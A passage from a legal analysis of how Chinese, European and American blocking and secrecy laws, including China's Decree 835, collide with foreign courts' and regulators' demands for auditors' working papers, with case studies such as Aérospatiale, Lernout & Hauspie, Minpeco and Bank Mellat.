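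In 2014 EY could not point to a blanket Chinese ban on sending audit papers to Hong Kong. Article 177 now comes close to such a ban for papers about a share listing. Its word for "abroad" covers Hong Kong, whereas Article 36 refers to foreign bodies and so, read literally, does not cover Hong Kong's regulator.

Other Chinese laws overlap with these two. Casares-Lauritsen, in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, groups the two with the rules on personal information, criminal judicial assistance and state secrets as laws that block information flows, and suggests that a company's exposure under them depends on "Who is asking, and for what". An auditor therefore can't clear a disclosure by checking one statute. A file on a Chinese bank might need approval under three of these laws, possibly from different authorities.

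### Decree 835 step by step

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two decrees. Decree 834 concerns supply chains, and Decree 835 lets the government forbid cooperation with any foreign measure it regards as an improper use of power outside the foreign state's territory.

In the first step, identification, the Ministry of Justice and other departments consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of Chinese people and organisations, and "other factors". The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the last item gives officials a great deal of discretion. Individuals and organisations may propose measures for examination (Sinocism, *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026), so a company that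 receives an unwelcome demand from a foreign regulator can ask the ministry to identify it as improper.

Once the ministry has identified a measure, no organisation or individual may implement it or help to implement it. The ministry "may" announce its finding, so it is arguable when the ban begins. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) dates the ban from the identification, while CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, dates it from the announcement. The second reading is more sensible, because nobody can obey a finding that the ministry has not made public.

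A Chinese citizen or organisation that needs to comply with the foreign measure can apply to the ministry for a waiver, giving its reasons and the scope it wants. Debevoise reads the ban as covering foreigners too, but the waiver as open only to Chinese applicants, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. On that reading, an accounting network's mainland firm could apply, but the American firm that had signed the group's audit report could not.

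If a person or company cooperates without a waiver, officials can summon them for an interview and order them to stop. The ministry can also issue them a prohibition order. According to CTILS, administrative penalties arise only if the recipient violates that order. The penalties include fines, limits on trade and cross-border data transfers, exclusion from government contracts, and restrictions on entering or leaving China. The decree sets no maximum fine.

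The Chinese government can also put foreign organisations and individuals on a Malicious Entity List if they promote or take part in implementing an identified measure. It can then refuse them visas, freeze their Chinese assets and forbid anyone in China to deal with them or send them data. The same restrictions can extend to any organisation that a listed person controls or helped to set up. CTILS expects the government to list politicians, think tanks and advisers, and generally not commercial companies. The wording does not guarantee this, and China has already used an older list against companies that sell supply-chain data and testing.

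Finally, a Chinese citizen or organisation harmed because someone implemented the foreign measure can sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop, even if no prohibition order has been issued. An auditor that handed over papers covered by an announcement could therefore avoid a fine but still have to defend a claim from its own client.

The decree covers more than sanctions. Article 19 sets out how it relates to Chinese laws on corruption, competition, export control, data security and judicial assistance, and Debevoise infers from this that foreign measures in those fields can qualify too. Where those Chinese laws have their own rules, those rules prevail. In *China's New Countermeasures Regulation*, Squire Patton Boggs expects that the decree could reach disclosure orders from EU member states. The older prohibitions would already block disclosure of most audit papers, so the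 decree mainly adds the private lawsuit and the power to retaliate against the foreign side.

#### The first uses

The ministry is publicly known to have used the decree twice, both times over requests for information rather than sanctions. On 15 May 2026 it condemned the European Commission's cross-border inquiries into Nuctech, a partly state-owned maker of security scanners that the Commission suspected of receiving distorting subsidies. On 19 August it did the same over JD.com, an online retailer. The Commission was examining JD.com's planned takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). Global Times' *China says EU's JD.com probe amounts to 'unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction'* reports that a ministry spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary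 information located in China.

According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026), the August announcement does not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover. It targets the flow of information out of China, but does not identify which requests or kinds of information are prohibited. CMS warns that it may cover suppliers, customers and banks if the Commission or the company asks them for help. The same presumably applies to an auditor with papers on JD.com's Chinese subsidiaries, who could not tell from the announcement whether a given schedule of sales was safe to send.

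*New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) interprets the Nuctech decision as a signal to other foreign regulators that seek data in China without a genuine connection to the case. By late August, CMS knew of no prohibition orders, listings under the decree or waivers. A US government advisory of 30 November, reprinted in *Risk to Businesses in China* (Tulsa Today, 2026), cites only the May and August decisions as uses of Decree 835. China's commerce ministry replied that its new rules are defensive and that law-abiding companies have nothing to worry about (*Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, Xinhua, 2026).

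Unlike these decisions, a blocking order of 2 May 2026 concerns business with sanctioned companies and has little to do with evidence. In it the Ministry of Commerce forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. The ministry acted under separate rules from 2021, which cover foreign interference in trade between China and third countries.

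The main laws compare as follows.

| Law | Trigger | What it covers | Who can open the way | Penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Law 68-678, Art. 1 bis | Gathering evidence for foreign proceedings | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information | Treaty channels; SISSE only gives opinions | Up to 6 months and €18,000; €90,000 for a firm | One well-known conviction (2007) |
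| Switzerland, Art. 271 | Official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil | Evidence-taking of any kind | Federal department or Federal Council | Normally up to 3 years | Occasional; conviction upheld in 2021 |
| Switzerland, Art. 273 | Passing a business secret to a foreign body | Secrets with a Swiss connection | The owner, if only private interests are at stake | Normally up to 3 years | Occasional; Adams (1976) |
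| China, Securities Law, Art. 177 | Sending documents abroad | Documents about securities business | Securities regulator and other departments | None in the article itself | No prominent penalty |
| China, Data Security Law, Art. 36 | Giving data to a foreign court or law-enforcement body | Any data stored in China | Competent Chinese authority | Up to 5 million yuan and loss of licence | No prominent penalty |
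| China, Decree 835 | Ministry of Justice identifies a foreign measure | Any act that implements or assists the measure | Ministry of Justice, by waiver | Fines and restrictions for breaching an order; damages | Two decisions in 2026 |

### When the audit itself may be unlawful

All of these laws apply to an auditor who already has the information and wants to send it somewhere. In supply-chain auditing in China, the law may prevent the auditor from collecting it.

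Demand for such audits comes largely from the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a 2021 American statute. It presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour and bars them from the United States unless the importer proves otherwise. Importers therefore pay outside firms to visit factories, interview workers and trace materials. The Chinese government rejects the accusation of forced labour and regards this work as support for hostile sanctions.

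In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Later that year Beijing's statistics bureau fined the company about $1.5 million for carrying out foreign-related statistical investigations without approval. The company announced in March 2025 that all five employees were free. Debevoise mentions reports that the real cause was unapproved supply-chain work connected with the American forced-labour law. The bureau cited only the missing approval, so the link to Xinjiang rests on press reporting. If the reports are right, the authorities used a licensing rule for surveys to stop a forced-labour audit, without needing a law against such audits.

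Article 13 of Decree 834 directs the authorities to act against any organisation or individual that investigates or collects information about supply chains in China in violation of laws, regulations, departmental rules or "relevant state provisions". Law firms disagree about how much this changes. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), the wording is broad enough to cover audits for forced labour and carbon footprints. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* describes the article as a cross-reference to existing data-security and national-security law, which makes audits riskier without forbidding legitimate ones. Debevoise expects unapproved audits for compliance with the American forced-labour law to count as unlawful collection, but thinks ordinary questions in a business deal probably would not.

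Steptoe's reading fits the text better, because the article punishes only collection that breaks some other rule. But those other rules extend well below the level of legislation, and an auditor may have trouble finding out what "relevant state provisions" include. According to the Justice Ministry's explanation, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), unauthorised collection of supply-chain data is prohibited. Read literally, that would require auditors to get permission even when their collection breaks no other rule.

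China has also acted against particular auditors. On 5 August 2026 the Ministry of Commerce prohibited everyone in China from transacting or cooperating with six American organisations, which it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. The six, named in Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026), include Verité, which researches and audits working conditions, and the Responsible Business Alliance, whose audit programme many electronics companies require of their suppliers. The ministry used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, not Decree 835. According to Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* (2026), the order did not freeze assets, ban anyone from entering the country or describe a specific audit or report that had caused offence.

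A ban on cooperation is still enough to end factory audits, because auditors need the factory to let them in. Mondaq's *Auditing The Auditors* (2026) contrasts these audits with the work of Altana, another of the six, which maps supply chains from shipping and customs records in other countries and can continue with less complete data. The day after the order, a Chinese chamber of commerce for the metals and minerals trade told its members to stop audits, training, fee payments and data submissions under the alliance's programmes, including its scheme for certifying smelters. Existing certificates will lapse as they come up for renewal. Although the order responded to an American measure, European companies also lose evidence, because the European Commission had formally recognised the scheme in October 2025 as a way for importers to meet the EU's rules on conflict minerals.

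Nobody has tested whether the ban covers an audit in China under a contract that a foreign head office signed abroad, though the chamber assumes that it does. Companies can apply for an exemption, but none is known to have obtained one for a listing of this kind.

An auditor who never enters the factory has no papers for a foreign court to demand, so it does not face a true conflict over disclosure. The importer bears the consequences, because American customs will hold its goods until it produces evidence that nobody may lawfully gather. It can buy elsewhere, but if it publicly cites the American law as its reason for leaving Chinese suppliers, it risks an investigation under a separate article of Decree 834 on discrimination against Chinese businesses.

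China may soon apply similar limits to corruption inquiries. In August 2026 the government published for comment a draft law that would require official approval for foreign anti-corruption investigations in China, according to Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026). The draft would also forbid Chinese companies and individuals to assist in unapproved investigations. If the final text covers companies' internal investigations, forensic accountants who trace suspicious payments would have much the same problem as factory auditors.

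### European and American relatives

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles a blocking statute. A foreign judgment or official demand for personal data is recognised or enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. However, the article does not affect the regulation's other grounds for transferring data. An auditor may be able to send personal data to an American court if the transfer is necessary for a legal claim, even when the court's order is not itself enforceable in the EU.

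The GDPR protects the people whom the data describe, and in some situations their explicit consent allows a transfer. An auditor can sometimes avoid the GDPR's transfer restrictions by blacking out names, but this would not help under Article 1 bis of the French law. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than the French penalties.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers of cloud computing and similar services to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where access would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers a demand, the provider may still comply under certain conditions. For example, the foreign legal system must require such demands to be reasoned and proportionate, and must let a court review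 the provider's objections. The provider must then hand over only the minimum data and normally tell its customer first.

An audit firm is usually the cloud company's customer. Article 32 would not stop the firm from sending its own papers abroad, but it would make it harder for a foreign authority to get them from the cloud company without the firm's knowledge.

The United States has usually been the target of blocking laws, but it has had one of its own since 1977. Its antiboycott rules penalise Americans for complying with certain foreign boycotts, including by supplying information about a company's business with a boycotted country. Casares-Lauritsen cites these rules to argue that China's approach is not unprecedented, but notes that American sanctions and export-control authorities do not accept foreign compulsion as a defence.

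Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the PROTECT USA Act in March 2025 in response to the EU's directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, which requires large companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The bill would bar American companies it defines as important to the national interest, such as government contractors and producers of raw materials, from complying with foreign rules of this kind. It would also stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

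The EU has narrowed its directive, which removes some of the pressure for the bill. If Congress did pass the bill, Europe could require an American mining company with Chinese suppliers to check its supply chain, while America forbade the company to comply and China punished whoever collected the information.

### Do governments mean to enforce them?

Critics have long argued that blocking statutes exist mainly so that companies can cite them in foreign courts. The best evidence comes from France, which has had one well-known conviction in the more than four decades since parliament widened its law, and that was for deceiving someone over the phone, not for obeying a court. The companies that cite the law usually have their own reasons to keep documents from an opponent. Even the 2022 reform produces an opinion that a company can show to a foreign judge. American judges have often discounted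 such statutes because violators seem to go unpunished.

Defenders can answer that counting prosecutions misses the cases in which a blocking statute works. If a French company sends a request through the Hague Convention and the American side accepts a narrower set of documents, the statute has worked without a prosecution. Critics also assume that people who resist disclosure want to resist. The Swiss asset manager wanted to cooperate with the US Department of Justice, and Adams volunteered his evidence. Because these laws also restrict people who are willing to disclose, they are more than an excuse for the unwilling.

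The criticism that blocking statutes are rarely enforced seems mostly right about France before 2022. It is less convincing for Switzerland, where courts have convicted people for handing information to foreign authorities. China is harder to judge. Its two decisions under Decree 835 seem partly intended as messages to the EU, and no one is known to have paid a fine under the decree. But the government can also detain staff, withhold licences and restrict travel, so people may obey it even without convictions.

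Chinese companies can also enforce this kind of rule themselves in court. Casares-Lauritsen describes a case in which a Singapore shipping line returned a cargo because its compliance programme raised concerns about American export controls. The manufacturer was on a US trade blacklist. Its Hong Kong affiliate sued, and the Shanghai Maritime Court awarded the affiliate about 5 million yuan, holding that complying with a foreign restriction was no defence. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in June 2026 as a model for lower courts.

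The court based its ruling on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and on a second ground, so the ruling is not a direct precedent for audit papers. The shipping line had also gone further than American law clearly required, which may be the most useful detail for auditors. An auditor that volunteers a whole file would probably find it harder to defend itself in a Chinese court than one that sent only the pages a foreign order named, though Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires approval even for those pages.

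## How courts weigh a foreign secrecy law

American and English judges agree that, if they have jurisdiction over an auditor, they can order it to produce papers even when producing them is a crime in the auditor's own country. Deciding when to do so is harder. Judges rely on comity, the respect a court gives to another country's laws and acts without having to follow them. Comity, which the American judge Bailey Aldrich described as "a blend of courtesy and expedience", rarely settles a case by itself.

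### Rogers and the five factors

During the Second World War the US government seized a Swiss holding company's assets as enemy property. The company sued to get them back, and the trial court ordered it to produce the records of its Swiss bank. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Societe Internationale, Etc. v. McGranery* (1953), the Swiss Federal Attorney took legal control of the bank's files in June 1950, two weeks before the deadline, saying that handing them over would violate Swiss law. The company obtained some consents and produced many of the records, but not all, and the trial court dismissed its suit.

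In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to produce records but reinstated the suit. The justices held that Swiss law did not take the records out of the company's control, but that a court should not dismiss a case because a party acting in good faith was unable to comply. The trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the gaps in its evidence. The justices said they would view the matter differently if a party had "deliberately courted legal impediments", as a firm might by moving its records to a country with strict secrecy laws.

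After *Rogers*, courts disagreed about when to consider the foreign law. In a 1976 case involving the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the Tenth Circuit viewed it as relevant only when a judge decides how to punish disobedience. Courts in New York consider it before they order disclosure. This is much better for an auditor, because under the Tenth Circuit's approach it must disobey an order before the court will consider the foreign law.

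Bermann's *The Hague Evidence Convention in the Supreme Court* describes how courts were also divided over how to reconcile full disclosure with the sensitivities of foreign states. The case that resolved this arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa in August 1980, which injured the pilot and a passenger. The plaintiffs sued the makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked them for documents. The companies replied that the French blocking statute allowed them to send evidence only through the Hague Evidence Convention, and that the Convention was in any case the only lawful route. France, Britain, West Germany and Switzerland filed briefs urging the Supreme Court to overturn the decision against the companies.

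In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Hague Evidence Convention is optional. The Convention's stated purpose is to "facilitate" the gathering of evidence, its wording is permissive, and no article obliges a country to use its procedures or give up its own. Five justices also declined to require litigants to try the Convention first, because it is often slow and expensive and less likely to produce the evidence. The other four would have had courts normally start with it. A trial judge must therefore decide in each case whether to use the Convention, considering the facts, the two countries' interests and the chance that it will work. The French companies won in part, because the Court rejected the appeals court's view that the Convention did not apply at all to a party already before an American court.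 It sent the case back so that these factors could be weighed.

A judge who has to make this comparison usually turns to a footnote in the *Aérospatiale* judgment. It endorses five factors from a draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law by legal experts. Hall and Archer (2020), in *Good faith standard for cross-border discovery subject to foreign nondisclosure laws*, quote them in full. In plainer words, they are:

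1. how important the documents are to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get it;
5. how far a refusal would undermine important American interests, or disclosure would undermine important interests of the country where the information is.

The factors have no fixed weights, and none of them covers the consequences for a person who must break one law to obey another. Lower courts therefore also consider hardship, including how likely punishment actually is and whether the party chose to be in the lawsuit. They are least sympathetic to a plaintiff, which can avoid the conflict by dropping its claim, and most sympathetic to a neutral witness.

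Courts also added good faith as a factor, which covers conduct before the lawsuit as well as during it. In a 2019 New York case, an investor who had lost about $110 million in a Russian bank sued Deloitte, whose Russian firm cited Russian laws on auditing, banking and personal data. According to Hall and Archer, the firm's own expert conceded that the auditing law probably had an exception for court proceedings, and that the documents could be released if the people concerned consented. The judge ordered the firm to make a good-faith effort to get their consent and to produce the remaining documents in redacted form. This approach is reasonable when consent is possible, but it would have done little in Belgium, where a client's consent may have no effect.

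### Lernout & Hauspie

Lernout & Hauspie Speech Products was a Belgian speech-recognition company whose collapse in 2000 led to many lawsuits in the United States. Investors accused its auditor, KPMG's Belgian firm, of taking part in a large securities fraud. The firm was also under criminal investigation in Belgium.

In September 2002 the investors asked for the firm's working papers, and it refused, citing Article 458, the Belgian secrecy offence. It recommended that they join the criminal case in Belgium as civil claimants. They did, and Belgian prosecutors let them read, but not copy, between 25 and 30 boxes of audit papers from 1998 to 2001. The investors then went back to the court in Massachusetts for an order requiring the firm to hand over copies.

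In *Filler v. Lernout*, Magistrate Judge Robert Collings of the federal district court in Massachusetts ordered KPMG to produce documents on 13 November 2003, relying on two exceptions to Belgian secrecy. KPMG argued that the self-defence exception covered only the few documents strictly necessary. Collings read it more broadly and accepted evidence from the investors' expert, Matthias Storme, that there was no reported case of the auditors' institute disciplining an auditor who was a defendant for breaking secrecy. He also read the exception for disclosures required by law as covering an American court order. KPMG's lawyer told him that the Belgian secrecy article contained no exception for court orders, but gave no substantial answer beyond that.

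Collings also thought it absurd to make the investors use letters rogatory, which are formal requests for help from one country's court to another's, to get papers they had already read. He doubted that the information was still secret. He ordered the firm to hand over its audit manuals as well, because it had not received them from its client in confidence.

His reading of the self-defence exception is doubtful. The exception lets an auditor choose what to reveal, but he used it as a reason to make the firm reveal everything, including papers that might prove the investors' case. The inspection in Belgium was a better argument for disclosure, since it is hard to see whom the firm was still protecting from the investors.

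#### The Brussels petition

The firm had until 1 December to comply. On 27 November, Thanksgiving Day in the United States, it asked a Brussels court to bar the investors from taking any step towards getting the papers, with a penalty of €1 million per investor for each violation. The ban would have covered even the meeting between the two sides' lawyers that Collings had ordered. The firm asked the court to rule without notifying the investors, but the court refused and set a hearing for 16 December.

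The investors asked the Massachusetts court for protection, and in December District Judge Patti Saris issued an antisuit injunction, ordering the firm to withdraw the Belgian case. Such an injunction binds only the party, but it can keep a foreign judge from deciding a case, so comity weighs heavily against it.

The firm appealed, and the First Circuit upheld the injunction on 8 March 2004 in *Quaak v. Klynveld Peat Marwick Goerdeler Bedrijfsrevisoren*. American appeals courts had disagreed about when to grant one. Some allowed it whenever a foreign case duplicated the American one and would slow it down. Others required a threat to the court's jurisdiction or to an important national policy. The First Circuit thought that the looser approach paid too little attention to comity, but it also declined to limit injunctions to the stricter approach's two grounds. Under its own test, the judge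 first asks whether the two cases involve the same parties and issues. If they do, the judge presumes that there should be no injunction, then considers whether the circumstances overcome that presumption, including the purpose of the foreign case, how far each case has progressed, the parties' conduct, the policies at stake and the risk to a just and speedy result.

The Brussels petition failed on nearly all of these points. Its only purpose was to stop the American investors from using an American order, and the penalties it sought were large enough to deter them. The investors' claims had already passed an early test of their strength, and the investors had seen the papers, so they were not fishing for evidence. The judges also thought that KPMG had brought the crisis on itself, because it could have pursued its objections through the American courts first or asked a Belgian court to clarify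 the law without seeking penalties. They acknowledged the firm's difficulty but saw it as partly a natural consequence of doing business in the United States.

The appeal concerned only the injunction. The firm's objection to the order to produce the papers was still pending in the trial court, so the First Circuit did not decide whether Collings had read Belgian law correctly.

### Applying the factors to KPMG

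Collings did not use the five factors because he thought they applied only to members of the Hague Evidence Convention, which Belgium had not joined. This is a narrow reading, since a Belgian auditor faces the same problem as a French one. It also leaves open whether the factors would have led him to the same order.

The importance of the documents favours the investors, because they were accusing the auditor itself of fraud and its working papers are the best record of what it knew. The request was also fairly specific, since the order covered four years of audit papers and the manuals, and Collings left the investors' broader demands to negotiation. The origin of the information favours KPMG, because a Belgian firm had prepared the papers about a Belgian company.

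It is less clear whether the investors had other ways to get the documents. The firm pointed to letters rogatory and to the Belgian prosecutor, who might release copies once the investigation ended. But no treaty obliged Belgian judges to respond, and the investigation had no known end date. The First Circuit considered these points when it reviewed the injunction and saw no reason to make the investors wait.

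The United States wants to protect investors from fraud, and Belgium wants people to be able to trust auditors with secrets. Belgium's interest looks weaker here because its own prosecutors had let the investors read the papers, and neither American judgment records an objection from the Belgian government.

Hardship and good faith don't change the analysis much. According to the translation Collings used, a breach of Article 458 then carried up to six months in prison, and the institute could strike an auditor off. Those penalties are serious, but the firm could not point to an auditor punished in a similar case. It had helped the investors by suggesting the Belgian route, but then refused them copies of papers they had already read. The Brussels petition came after the order to produce, so it could count only if a judge later had to decide on sanctions. The factors support the order, even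 if Collings was wrong about Belgian law and compliance was a crime.

If the investors had never seen the boxes, they could not argue that the information was no longer secret, and Belgium's interest would be stronger because no Belgian authority had given them access. Their request would probably be less precise too. The papers would be just as important, however, and the firm would still be accused of fraud, so a judge would probably still order production. The judge might first require the investors to seek the papers through the Belgian criminal case, or allow the firm to black out the names of unrelated clients.

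If the inspection had still taken place but the investors had sued only the company's executives, and the court could reach the auditor only as a witness, the exception for self-defence would no longer apply, so producing the papers would more clearly be a crime. The papers would also matter less, because nobody would have to prove what the auditor knew, and the hardship would be greater because the firm was not accused of anything. The result could easily change. A judge might order only the pages that the investors had identified in Belgium, or refuse altogether if the executives' own records covered the same events. But a firm that is only a witness can still be ordered to produce its papers. Price Waterhouse's British firm was not a defendant in the BCCI litigation and had to produce its papers, largely because it had not tried hard enough to get permission.

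### Minpeco, where secrecy prevailed

In 1979 and early 1980 the price of silver rose sharply and then crashed. Traders who had lost money, including a company owned by the Peruvian government, sued a group of investors and firms for manipulating the market. One defendant, the Swiss bank Banque Populaire Suisse, through which some of the others had traded, cited Swiss bank secrecy, at least in part, in response to 27 of 47 written questions and 68 of 70 requests for documents.

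In *Minpeco, S.A. v. Conticommodity Services, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 1987), decided soon after *Aérospatiale*, Judge Morris Lasker refused to order a bank to disclose more information. He used an older set of factors that New York courts had developed rather than the five in *Aérospatiale*, and condensed them to four: national interests, hardship, the importance of the information, and good faith.

He considered both countries' interests strong. He distinguished Swiss bank secrecy, which protects customers' privacy, from blocking statutes, which he called "sham" laws. The Swiss government had also sent the court two official statements objecting to any breach of its banking law. But customers can waive bank secrecy, so it protects them more than it protects the Swiss state. By this reasoning, Belgium's secrecy rule for auditors should carry more weight than Switzerland's rule for banks, because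 clients probably cannot waive the Belgian rule.

The bank also faced real hardship, because its employees risked up to six months in prison. Swiss customers could start a criminal case themselves, so a promise from prosecutors would not have protected the staff. The plaintiffs' experts suggested that heavy American fines might give the bank a defence of necessity in Switzerland. Lasker disliked this idea because it would encourage American judges to raise their fines to control the outcome of Swiss trials.

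The evidence of the bank's good faith was mixed. The bank had produced over 18,000 documents, made twelve witnesses available for 48 days of questioning and asked customers for waivers. But it had entered the American silver market without first getting those waivers, and Lasker thought it had expected Swiss law to protect it.

Two facts seem to have decided the case. First, the information still secret mostly concerned customers whom nobody had sued. Nearly all the customers who were defendants had already waived secrecy, and the one who refused had given documents to an American regulator, which passed them on to the plaintiffs. Second, the bank had settled while the judge was considering the motion, so it was in the position of a witness. He could no longer enter judgment against it for disobedience, and was unwilling to fine a witness for refusing to commit a crime in its own country.

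An auditor's earlier cooperation can affect how a court weighs a foreign secrecy law. The bank had already disclosed so much that the remaining information did not justify a breach of Swiss law. KPMG weakened its position by refusing to copy papers that its opponents had already read.

### The English approach

English courts weigh the actual risk of prosecution abroad against the importance of the documents to a fair trial, without a set list of factors. Lord Justice Gross set out this approach in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2019). A judge can order a party to break its own country's criminal law, but should not do so lightly, and can limit who sees the documents.

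Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank in which the government has a large stake, was claiming about $1.7 billion from the British Treasury over a 2009 sanctions order that the UK Supreme Court had held unlawful. It had disclosed some 33,000 documents but blacked out customers' details in about a third of them, citing Iranian, Turkish and South Korean law. The bank offered to replace the names with codes, but not to supply a list matching the codes to customers. The Treasury would accept the codes if a restricted group of officials, lawyers and experts, known as a confidentiality ring, received that list.

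Both sides accepted that giving the Treasury the list would break Iranian law. The bank's expert, Mohammad Hedayati-Kakhki, wrote that disclosure carried "a very real risk of prosecution", but his only example was the arrest of four bank employees who had spread the details of more than 200,000 customers without authorisation. Gross found this far removed from a bank obeying a court order. He also reasoned that Iran had a financial interest in the bank's claim, and so had a reason not to prosecute the bank for doing what the claim required. The Treasury had found no Iranian-law expert, apparently because the people it approached feared repercussions, but the trial judge had not accepted this as evidence of danger to the bank.

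The need for the names was easier to establish. The bank claimed to have lost customers because of the sanctions, and the Treasury wanted to know whether any of them had become insolvent, completed their deals by another route or used front companies. Gross thought it unrealistic to try a claim for lost custom without knowing who the customers were. The bank did not help its case by indicating that "if push came to shove" it would disobey. The court upheld the order for the Iranian documents.

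The trial judge did, however, refuse to order the bank to list the documents at its Turkish branch, because the risk of prosecution in Turkey was too great. An English court can therefore refuse an order, but the party that wants to withhold documents needs evidence of what prosecutors do, not just a statute that forbids disclosure.

The same approach has since succeeded against American secrecy law. Investors sued Standard Chartered, a British bank, for about £1.5 billion over statements about its compliance with sanctions and money-laundering rules. The bank wanted to withhold reports it had made to the US authorities about suspicious transactions, and its confidential communications with its American supervisors. The Solicitors Journal's *Standard Chartered PLC fails to resist disclosure of US regulatory documents* reports that unauthorised disclosure of some of this material is a crime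 in the United States, punishable by up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The American regulators had refused to consent to the disclosure of most of the material.

On 5 December 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld an order to disclose the documents to a confidentiality ring. *Disclosure*, an account of the case by the law firm Cooley, explains that the bank's expert had not assessed the risk of punishment for obeying a foreign court, and that neither side had found an example of such punishment. The court noted that past prosecutions are relevant but not essential. It refused to treat secrecy owed to a regulator as more important than other serious duties of confidence. It also observed that comity "cuts both ways", so an English court can expect foreign authorities to respect its orders too. The regulators had not intervened. The parties settled after seeing the draft judgment, so the documents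 may never have been disclosed.

These cases have an important limit for auditors, because all the parties resisting disclosure were litigants. According to Halkerston's *English disclosure processes and foreign blocking statues*, an English court will not order a foreign non-party to produce documents that it keeps abroad, except in exceptional circumstances. In the leading example, from 1986, a judge cancelled an order for an American bank to produce records from its New York office. An audit firm in Price Waterhouse's position would probably have been safer if the lawsuit had been in London and its documents abroad.

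### Do courts favour their own rules?

Critics object that judges who weigh a foreign secrecy law against their own procedures nearly always favor their own. In 2014, Halkerston found that parties who cited the French blocking statute in English cases had lost "without exception". The leading English textbook on disclosure, which Gross quoted, concludes that courts will "rarely be persuaded" to refuse an order on the ground of foreign law and that the threatened punishment is usually "more illusory than real". Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote for the four dissenters in *Aérospatiale*, feared the same in American courts, where judges know their own rules well and often understand foreign ones poorly.

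The way courts balance these interests gives critics some support. Documents usually reach this stage only because they are relevant, so the importance factor favours disclosure from the start. Judges understand the domestic interest at first hand but usually hear about the foreign one from experts whom the parties pay. Evidence about punishment is also partly circular. If foreign prosecutors do not charge people because they acted under a court order, judges will cite the lack of prosecutions as a reason to issue more orders, so the prosecutors' restraint reduces the weight given to their own country's law.

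One argument for letting courts override a foreign secrecy law is that foreign law would otherwise decide what evidence a domestic court may see. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, made this point in *Brannigan v Davison* (1997), a case about witnesses in New Zealand who feared prosecution in the Cook Islands. It refused to give them an absolute right to stay silent, but thought that ignoring the danger altogether would be "a reproach to any legal system" and expected judges to have some discretion.

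Halkerston warns against treating the English results as a rule. The French statute accounts for most of them, and the experts in one case described the chance of prosecution as "weak", "very low", "purely theoretical" and "nil, practically speaking". A party with stronger evidence might have done better, as Bank Mellat did over its Turkish documents. A count of wins and losses also leaves out the terms of the orders. The Deloitte firm had to seek consents before producing anything, and Standard Chartered's documents would have gone only to a restricted group.

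American courts have not always favored disclosure. In three decisions between 1959 and 1962, the Second Circuit gave so much weight to foreign bans that lawyers later argued it could not order production that foreign law prohibited. All three decisions involved non-party witnesses. By 1968, the court had moved to balancing the competing interests.

The critics seem right about the outcomes but only partly right about the cause. A firm that has profited from a market, or brought a claim there, has a weak complaint when a judge applies the local rules to it. The objection that the evidence about prosecutions is circular is stronger, especially when a government has only recently begun to enforce its ban. An auditor from that country would have no past cases to cite, and although an English court does not strictly require any, their absence would probably count against the auditor.

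## American audit regulators and Chinese secrecy law, 2011 to 2026

A court weighs foreign secrecy law one request at a time, but a regulator that decides which auditors may work in its market can also bar a firm that does not comply. American regulators first tried this against Chinese audit firms and later threatened the firms' clients instead. The two approaches produced quite different kinds of access.

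### What a foreign audit firm owes

Section 102 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires foreign firms to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board applies this duty even to firms that play a "substantial role" in another firm's audit report, for instance by doing most of the audit of a subsidiary that provides at least 20% of the group's revenue.

The registration form asks a firm to consent to later requests for documents. After the European Union objected, the PCAOB let foreign applicants leave out the consent if they supplied a legal opinion that their home law forbade it. Luo found that none of the European affiliates of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had signed the consent. The Big Four's Chinese affiliates did not sign it either when they registered in 2004. According to the SEC's *Corrected Order on the Basis of Offers of Settlement of Certain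 Respondents* (2015), the PCAOB registered them anyway and wrote to each firm that this "does not relieve" it of the obligation to cooperate. Dahua, a smaller Beijing firm, repeated in its annual reports to the PCAOB that Chinese law prevented it from handing over papers directly. The PCAOB never replied, and Dahua took this as acceptance.

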